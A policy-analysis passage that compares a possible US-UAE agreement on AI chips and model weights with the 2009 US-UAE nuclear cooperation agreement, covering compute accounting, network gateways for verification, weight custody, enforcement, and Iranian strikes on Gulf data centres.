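The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less worried in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's announcement two weeks later makes his account more credible.

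Staffing may be a more basic limit. Someone has to follow up when a chip fails to respond to a location check, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors could confirm that a chip is in Abu Dhabi without knowing who is using it or why. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This problem is much more serious for an agreement that limits training than for the Chip Security Act, which is mostly about smuggling. A forbidden training run could take place on chips that never left their approved building.

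*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests "compute accounting" as a way to check how chips were used. A data centre would log what its chips did, inspectors would verify the log, and the operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few to carry out a violation.

The Emirati company in the earlier example had 20,000 GB300 chips, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which provide about 18 million H100-days of computing a year. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million, so the company would have to account for at least 84 per cent of its computing to rule out such a run. If inspectors had to cover all 100,000 chips on the campus, the figure would rise to 97 per cent. As with the reprocessing plant, a small percentage error matters more when the total is larger.

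Verifying the log is the difficult part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks, on the chips, around them and among the staff. They include certificates that the hardware produces, taps on network cables, sensors, reruns of part of the work, and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several layers makes sense because each has weaknesses. For example, a chip can sign a statement about the program it is running, but both governments then have to trust the chip, and the Emirati government might suspect that an American chip was also reporting other information.

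*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes getting around that problem by putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world. The gateway would turn all the data passing through it into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. A passive splitter would divide the light in the optical fibre so that the operator could see exactly what the inspectors were getting.

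Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes and ask for the matching data. The operator would send it to a separate, secure facility, which would rerun the work to check whether the declared model produced those answers. Only a sample would need to be rerun. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however much traffic there was. Detecting a smaller share of false records with the same confidence would require a larger sample.

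The design is meant to work for data centres with 100,000 chips or more, but nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave the rerunning to other researchers, which is not easy because the same model can give slightly different results each time. They also assume that someone is watching the building for other connections.

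Their gateway is meant to stop the results of a secret training run from getting out, but it would not directly stop the run either. It would be useful against a Chinese customer collecting a finished model from Abu Dhabi, but less so if the UAE trained a model and used it on the same site. Even then, answers sent to outside users would pass through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on taps for the cables between the chips.

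Finding undeclared data centres is a separate problem, as finding undeclared centrifuge plants is for the IAEA. Uranium particles can reveal undeclared enrichment, but AI training leaves no equivalent trace. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 8,000 H100s for a year and draw about 11 megawatts, including cooling. That much electricity use is hard to hide, but many ordinary data centres use as much.

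### Why nobody can take an inventory of weights

A one-terabyte file can hold a trillion weights. A network connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy it in a little over 13 minutes. Cankaya and colleagues describe 100-gigabit links as typical at the edge of a data centre, which could copy it in 80 seconds.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an undeclared copy creates no shortfall for inspectors to find. Suppose the UAE declares ten copies of a model and inspectors visit all ten. They can compute a hash of each file to confirm that it is the declared model and that nobody has changed it. But if someone had put an eleventh copy on a drive in a desk, the ten declared copies would all still be there, and the "material unaccounted for" would still be zero.

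The same problem affects deletion. If the American developer leaves Abu Dhabi, inspectors can watch the cloud company erase its copies of the weights, but they can't confirm that no other copies exist. In a nuclear agreement, by contrast, the United States can weigh the returned fuel and compare it with what it sent.

Inspectors would also have much less time to detect stolen weights than missing nuclear fuel. The IAEA has months to notice that fresh reactor fuel is missing, because the thief would still have to enrich it. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use it as soon as it is on suitable chips. Four GB300s have enough memory to hold a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, so counting chips would still limit what a thief could do, but it would not reveal a copy running on a single server. By the time an inspector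 learned of the copy, whoever had it could have made others.

The significant quantity of weights is therefore a single copy, and the detection time would have to be minutes. No inspection system works that fast, so security depends almost entirely on preventing the copy. Inspectors can test the locks, check who holds the encryption keys and read the access logs. A gateway could also record outgoing data, but only after it is installed. These checks can provide evidence that a copy is unlikely, but they cannot prove that none exists. This strengthens the case for the second custody option in the draft, in which an American operator holds the keys, because the United States would then have less to verify about the host.

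One advantage of weights over plutonium is that they go out of date. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a leading model may be unremarkable in two or three. An undetected copy would still matter if the model had dangerous abilities, since those would remain after a better model came out.

### G42's "Common Operating Picture"

The UAE says it is already building something like compute accounting. On 23 February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop a "Common Operating Picture" of the American chips in its data centres. The system would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and show whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track computing down to the level of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

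If G42's tracking works, it could be more informative than a location check. A record of each customer's computing use would help identify anyone over the November rule's limit for Chinese companies. But G42 does not explain what it would record about each token, or whether the tracking would cover training as well as answers to customers. It also does not mention an inventory of weights.

It is also unclear how much of the system exists. In November 2025 G42 wrote that its chip approval built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration", though that phrase may have meant only a shared understanding. Three months later G42 announced that it intended to develop a common operating picture. The UAE Embassy now says, on a web page updated since July 2026, that G42 is "piloting" it.

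The accounts of who will see the data differ too. The embassy promises "US partners" a real-time view, with tracking of every token and workload. G42's announcement offers "structured engagement channels" with the authorities, which could mean a live feed or a quarterly meeting. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee the day after the announcement that the system "could allow" American policymakers "total transparency". Helberg also described it as a pilot "on a voluntary basis". G42 could presumably narrow it or switch it off without breaking a promise, unless an unpublished document forbids this.

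No independent test of the system appears to be public. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* reasonably treats the controls as the company's own description until there is evidence that they work. Even an ordinary review of AI cloud companies, SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, could not test Core42's Emirati sites because of compliance restrictions, though it found Core42's engineers very helpful. Those restrictions may well be good security, but they mean that outsiders know little about these data centres except what G42 tells them.

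### What the 2009 fallback would add

The closest nuclear model is the fallback in the 2009 agreement. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards, American inspectors could demand records and take their own measurements. The Common Operating Picture offers only something like the records, without independent measurements. G42 would build and run the instruments and decide what to show.

An AI version of the fallback could use the same rights. American inspectors would count the racks, compare serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and install a server for location checks. They could later add a network gateway, if a working one is developed. They could also check the Common Operating Picture's records against their own. The nuclear fallback covers only American-linked goods. That restriction would matter less for AI while nearly all the advanced chips in the UAE are American, but a training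 limit covering every make of chip would need wider access.

Hussain (2026), in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute, proposes a more modest start. The US–UAE rules would formally include location trackers, the UAE would report on the status of the chips after each shipment, and the size of later shipments would depend on how well the UAE complied. This plan was sensible in January 2026, but it became harder to carry out in July, when BIS stopped requiring G42 to ask permission for each shipment.

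### Trade secrets and customer data

Companies and host governments have good reasons to dislike inspection. An inspector inside a data centre might learn how a developer's model works, or read what its customers have typed. On an Emirati campus, those customers could include hospitals, banks and the armed forces. The UAE may not want American officials to see their data, and it may suspect that anything the officials learned about G42 would reach its American competitors.

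The simpler checks, such as counting racks, require no access to code or data. A location ping reveals little more than which chip responded and roughly where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes a way to classify what chips are doing from high-level measurements, also without seeing any code. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says location checks would let BIS approve more exports because it could worry less about diversion. That would help most buyers, but G42 can already buy as many chips as it likes.

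According to the U.S. House of Representatives document, the 2009 agreement requires the United States, as far as American law allows, to keep information from Emirati safeguards out of public view and to try to protect it as well as the UAE or the IAEA would. Safeguards must also avoid "undue interference" in either country's nuclear work. An AI agreement could copy both provisions and add a ban on giving competing companies what inspectors learn.

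Workload checks are harder to reconcile with privacy. Cankaya and colleagues hide the data from the inspectors, but the operator has to keep everything it might later need to produce, for as long as the agreement requires. They estimate that each token sent to a customer takes up about 200 bytes, so a service producing a million tokens a second would store more than 6 petabytes of outgoing data a year. A large data centre could afford that, but a hospital might not want its patients' questions kept for years. Rerunning the work also requires the model, so the verification facility would need its own copy of the weights, and the two governments would have to guard that site too.

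Some companies worry about trust as much as secrecy. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would damage confidence in American technology abroad. A sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers there already face new compliance requirements, but said he would gladly install Nvidia's software if it helped them get chips.

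The UAE would have trouble making the strongest privacy objection, because its embassy already advertises a system that tracks every token and workload and gives American partners a real-time view. If this is accurate, the UAE has offered to reveal more than most of these checks would require. American cloud companies, which would hold the most valuable weights on the campus, have made no comparable public offer.

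## Where the comparison fails on bargaining and enforcement

The United States would have to persuade the UAE to sign an AI agreement, and would then need some way to undo or punish any breach that inspectors caught. The nuclear agreement is a weaker guide to both problems than its clauses suggest, although a few of the differences between the two cases favour the United States.

### Taking things back

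After a serious breach of the nuclear agreement, the United States can demand its fuel and equipment back, paying fair market value. Once fresh fuel is returned, the UAE can no longer use it, and both governments are roughly where they were before the sale.

A right of return doesn't work for an AI model, because inspectors cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy. Even if the United States exercised that right in full, the other country could still have the model.

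The 35,000 chips in G42's November 2025 authorisation would be much easier to ship home than a reactor, but they age quickly. If a chip loses its value evenly over four years, a two-year dispute would use up half of that value, compared with about 3 per cent of the life of a reactor designed to run for 60 years. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that once the United States has exported the chips, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon".

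Washington would probably worry more about the lost time than the lost value. The nuclear agreement requires 90 days' notice of termination. If it took that long to get G42's chips back, the chips could finish nearly three training runs of 10^26 operations first, and the UAE would keep the resulting models. An AI agreement would therefore need to let the United States stop the chips within days of alleging a breach, while the two sides were still disputing it. It would also need to provide compensation for the UAE if the allegation proved false.

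A remedy can deter a breach without undoing the harm, and the UAE is unusually easy to punish because it has so much money in America. An Emirati fund could deposit an agreed sum with a neutral bank and lose it if arbitrators found that model weights had escaped through the UAE's fault. Under the nuclear agreement, the United States pays the UAE for what it takes back, whereas here the UAE would pay. A deposit might make the UAE guard the weights more carefully, but no sum would make up for the escape of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

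### Refuelling a reactor, replacing a chip

A reactor like those at Barakah stops about every 18 months so its operator can replace part of the fuel. If nobody will sell the operator more fuel, the reactor eventually shuts down. Installed chips need electricity, cooling and the occasional spare part, but they can keep running for years after the supplier stops selling.

The UAE depends on America for AI in ways it never did for nuclear fuel. It can buy fuel from several countries and hold reserves, so an American refusal to supply fuel might never stop the Barakah nuclear plant. Nearly all the UAE's advanced chips are American, and their owners want software updates and newer models well before the chips need replacing.

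A host that loses access to new chips also falls behind even while its old ones still work. Belfield's estimates for 2023 and 2030 imply that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a host with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind the leaders by a factor of about 14 in two years.

Washington can also withdraw American models overnight, as the Fable 5 order showed, but a host with its own chips can switch to another model. A chip embargo would be much harder to escape, but the host might not feel it for a year or more. Even if the host then fell behind, its models would keep any dangerous abilities they already had. Dependence on imported chips should discourage cheating by a host that wants to stay near the frontier, but it would do little to deter one that already had the model it wanted.

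### What the UAE would be giving up

In 2009 the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing plants that it did not have and had little commercial reason to build. Computing, however, is the purpose of its AI investment. The campus's first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), compared with about $20 billion for the Barakah contract. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Its planned 5 gigawatts is close to the 5.6 gigawatts that Barakah's four reactors can produce together.

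Emirati officials now describe AI much as their predecessors described oil. In October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In the May speech, Al Otaiba noted that the UAE had left OPEC, the oil exporters' group, after nearly 60 years, and said that "the new club is built on AI". A government that sees AI this way will want much more in return for accepting a training limit than it wanted for accepting Article 7.

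The UAE might still accept a limit on the largest training runs in exchange for other benefits, because it could keep exporting AI services, which means running models for customers. It would lose the chance to own a leading model instead of reselling someone else's, and how much that matters depends largely on how far it trusts its suppliers.

### The sovereignty case for host control

The UAE has good reasons not to trust completely that it will keep its access to American models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, Reuters reported. OpenAI's recent agreements in Abu Dhabi cover energy companies and the public sector (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If ministries and oil companies come to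 rely on one American model, another order like the one against Fable 5 could stop much of their work.

Few governments would accept these terms for their water supply or their courts. A government that cannot examine or adjust a model also has to accept the developer's decisions about what the model will refuse to do, how well it handles Arabic and when to retire it. The training limit would bind only the host, in a field where no treaty has given any country special status.

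Host control would mean control by the Emirati government. Adamson pointed out that the Gulf states are not democracies and have a history of surveillance and human rights abuses. An Emirati operator with its own copy of a leading model could remove the safeguards against using it for surveillance or abuse, and Emiratis could not object through elections. The sovereignty argument also doesn't help third countries, which would face the consequences if the model's weights leaked from Abu Dhabi.

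These objections apply mainly to the most capable models. A model a couple of years old is enough to keep a hospital or ministry working during a dispute with the United States, which is why the draft agreement lets an Emirati organisation hold older models. The United States could also promise notice before it withdraws a newer model, except in an emergency. The UAE is entitled to services that nobody abroad can suddenly switch off, but it has a much weaker claim to the weights of the newest model.

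### A bargain without a treaty underneath

By 2009 the UAE had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA had been in force since October 2003. Article 7 therefore tightened a promise that the UAE and nearly all its neighbours had already made. A limit on AI training would be a new kind of promise, and the UAE might be the only country to have made it.

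The IAEA also does more in the nuclear agreement than inspect. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives document requires the United States to consider whether the IAEA's board has taken measures before it punishes the UAE for breaking safeguards. If the two governments disagree about physical security, either can ask for an IAEA expert mission, whose findings the United States must also consider. These provisions make an accusation easier to believe and somewhat easier for the UAE to accept, although the United States does not have to follow the IAEA's opinion.

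Without such a body, American officials would investigate the alleged breach, decide whether it had happened and choose the penalty, and American companies might gain from the result. The third party in the draft agreement would help, but it would start with no reputation.

The best reply is that the United States signed its first nuclear cooperation agreements in 1955, two years before the IAEA existed and thirteen before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. American inspectors checked compliance at first, and the IAEA took over later. An AI agreement with the UAE could likewise come before a global system and perhaps help create one.

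Those early bargains also show the danger of vague promises. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor, with American heavy water it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. It then called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. If an AI agreement banned "dangerous" training without setting a numerical threshold, a country could similarly claim that its training wasn't dangerous.

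### Owners who can change their minds

Private ownership alone doesn't make AI different, since private companies sell reactors too. But a buyer depends less and less on a reactor company's permission once the reactor is built, while an AI company's customer needs its cooperation every day. An agreement between governments cannot guarantee that cooperation. More than a year after the campus announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for the fifth of the capacity it was expected to take, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026.

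The host may also come to own part of the supplier. Lee reports that funds in the region are discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the President's brother, controls G42. If Emirati state funds bought shares in OpenAI, the company would be expected to enforce the custody rules on its landlord, its customers and some of its shareholders.

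Owning shares does not give an investor the right to copy the weights, and the government committee that reviewed the Dubai Ports World purchase can already put conditions on foreign investors. An AI agreement could bar investors from the host state from taking board seats or seeing technical information. It should also require the operator to report breaches directly to the US government, so that a company would be committing an offence if it stayed silent for fear of upsetting an investor.

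The pace of AI is a separate difficulty. A thirty-year agreement would span about seven lifetimes of a four-year chip. If amending it required both governments' consent, as the nuclear agreement does, the old threshold would stay in place whenever they could not agree on a new one. The UAE's allowance would then shrink every year relative to what American companies were doing, and the United States would have little reason to agree to a change.

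The draft's ten-year term helps, and a fallback rule would too. For example, if a review failed, the threshold could rise automatically to a fixed fraction of the largest known American training run. This rule would suit only an agreement meant to preserve the American lead. If the agreement were meant to contain dangerous abilities, a neutral panel would have to set the threshold by testing what models of that size could do.

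### Other sellers

In 2009, the UAE could have bought reactors without an American agreement, from countries such as France or Russia. But the main exporters, including China, shared some rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. No equivalent body sets rules for selling AI chips or releasing models, and China does not belong to Pax Silica.

China is the obvious alternative supplier of chips. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. DW cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies report that the UAE had already cut all of those ties in 2023. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the UAE had cut every tie in 2023, it would have had none left to give up in 2025. Al Otaiba said in May that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging".

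Chinese companies rent American chips abroad and buy smuggled ones, which suggests that Huawei's chips are worse or scarcer and that the UAE would lose a lot by switching to them. For now, the United States probably has a stronger position in chips than it ever had in reactors, where South Korea could supply the whole power station.

That position could weaken within the life of an agreement. Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that computing infrastructure is "sticky", meaning that customers who install it tend to stay. This favours whoever sells first, and a US government that pushed too hard for limits might lose the sale. An embargo could also do lasting damage to American companies, because a host that had rebuilt its data centres around Chinese chips would be slow to switch back.

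DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, so the UAE can download them without asking the US or Chinese government. An Emirati company that lost access to an American model could run a published one the same week, on American chips it already owned, whereas a nuclear customer unwilling to accept US terms had to find another vendor and then wait years for a power station.

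The threat to withdraw American models is only as strong as their lead over the best published ones. That lead may hardly matter for office work, but it would matter more for scientific research or cyber defence, where a customer has reason to pay for the best. An American negotiator should therefore ask for the most while the lead is wide, and should not rely on the threat to enforce a ten-year training limit when the UAE might be able to do without the models within three years.

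### What the war did to Gulf data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Many people lost access to payments, banking and other services.

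On 23 March Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*, 2026). Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. By September AWS was telling customers to move elsewhere and could not say when repairs would finish. It could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones or only in Bahrain (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Cloud companies normally protect data by keeping copies in several buildings in the same region, but the damage in Bahrain affected several buildings at once.

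In April a senior officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened the Stargate UAE AI campus with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States followed through on its threats to attack Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Its September report describes the threat to the campus but no strike on it.

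The UAE is now redesigning the project. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus, and officials were considering underground halls, air defences and sites inside mountains for military data. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, which may be consistent with these changes.

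Dispersal would make the data centres harder to destroy and harder to inspect. Instead of covering a single site in one trip, inspectors would have to visit many, some of them underground. The war is pushing AI data centres towards the kind of site that makes enrichment plants difficult to monitor.

### Custody under fire

The nuclear agreement has no clause about war. The closest provision lets the United States have spent fuel sent abroad in "exceptional circumstances", but this would be of little use during a missile attack because radioactive fuel can't be moved quickly. Model weights are much easier to remove. An operator in Abu Dhabi can erase them and lose only the service, because the developer has other copies at home.

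An AI agreement could let the American operator erase the model weights without asking the UAE whenever staff have to leave or armed people enter the building. Keeping the encryption keys outside the region would protect copies on any drives that survived. Weights in a chip's working memory disappear soon after the power fails, but those on a drive remain, and after a strike, firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews might have access to the drives. The operator should have a right to collect or destroy the drives before anyone clears the site.

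Seizure of a data center would be less disastrous than seizure of an enrichment plant if the operator managed to erase the weights or withdraw the keys. Whoever seized it would have the chips but no frontier model, though they could still load a published model or start training a new one. The agreement could also let the operator permanently disable the chips, but the UAE would understandably object to an American company being able to destroy billions of dollars of Emirati property during an invasion. A temporary lock that the two governments could lift together would be easier to accept.

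Customers need protection too, because erasing a model during a false alarm could cut off hospitals when they are busiest. RUSI notes that AWS advised customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict, and questions whether national laws are flexible enough to allow this. In an AI agreement, the UAE could consent in advance to public services running abroad in wartime, much as the United States consented in advance, in the nuclear agreement, to used fuel going to Europe. Estonia already keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg over which it retains legal control.

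The operator should report damage directly to both governments. DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities had repeatedly downplayed or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes. Many governments do this in wartime to keep up morale and deny the enemy useful information. But Washington would need to know within hours whether a hall that held model weights was still physically secure.

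The rules on military use also affect how exposed the campus is to attack. As RUSI explains, an attacker may lawfully strike a data centre that serves both civilians and armed forces if the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell which data centres serve both. The Emirati armed forces may now buy advanced chips, so an enemy could claim that any large Emirati data centre was a military target. Keeping military work at separate, declared sites would weaken that claim. This separation would not have stopped Iran, which probably did not know whether the buildings it hit were used for military work.

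A custody clause cannot protect a data centre from attack. At most, it can ensure that an attack leads to a copy of a model being destroyed rather than released, and specify in advance who gives the order to destroy it.

### A closer match in Saudi Arabia

A US-operated AI campus resembles the "black-box" enrichment plant proposed for Saudi Arabia more than it resembles the UAE's nuclear promise. Because the UAE promised in Article 7 not to enrich uranium, it has no enrichment plant to guard, seize or evacuate. In the Saudi plan, Americans would keep local staff away from the centrifuges. The arrangement in Abu Dhabi is close to this, with model weights in place of centrifuges.

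Saudi engineers who seized the plant would have to work out how to run it, whereas many people in Abu Dhabi already know how to use AI chips. But a stolen AI model goes out of date, while centrifuge designs from the 1970s can still produce bomb material. There is also an alternative to the campus that doesn't require trusting the host. An American company can serve Gulf customers from another country, with some delay and some loss of Emirati control.

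If the black box is the right comparison, the UAE's nuclear record is weaker evidence than its ambassador suggests. The UAE has gone without a sensitive plant for 17 years, but that doesn't show how it would treat one that foreigners were running on its territory, perhaps during a war or a dispute with Washington.

Some criticisms of the Saudi plan also apply to the Abu Dhabi campus. Critics want the black-box terms in writing before anyone builds the enrichment plant, and they want inspections that extend beyond it. The public AI documents contain neither, and the first data halls are nearly ready. Someone who opposes the Saudi plant but welcomes the campus can reasonably answer that today's models are less dangerous than a supply of enriched uranium. That may not be true of the models of 2030, so the agreement should let the United States keep a new model out of the Gulf even if it has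 allowed every earlier one in.

The black box also wouldn't cover all the computing capacity going to the UAE. By Adamson's figure, American cloud companies operate about 80 per cent of it. On the rest, Emirati companies can train what they like and keep the weights. American technical controls wouldn't restrict that training, so limiting it would require a promise from the UAE. The UAE would give up far more by promising not to train large models than it did by agreeing to Article 7.
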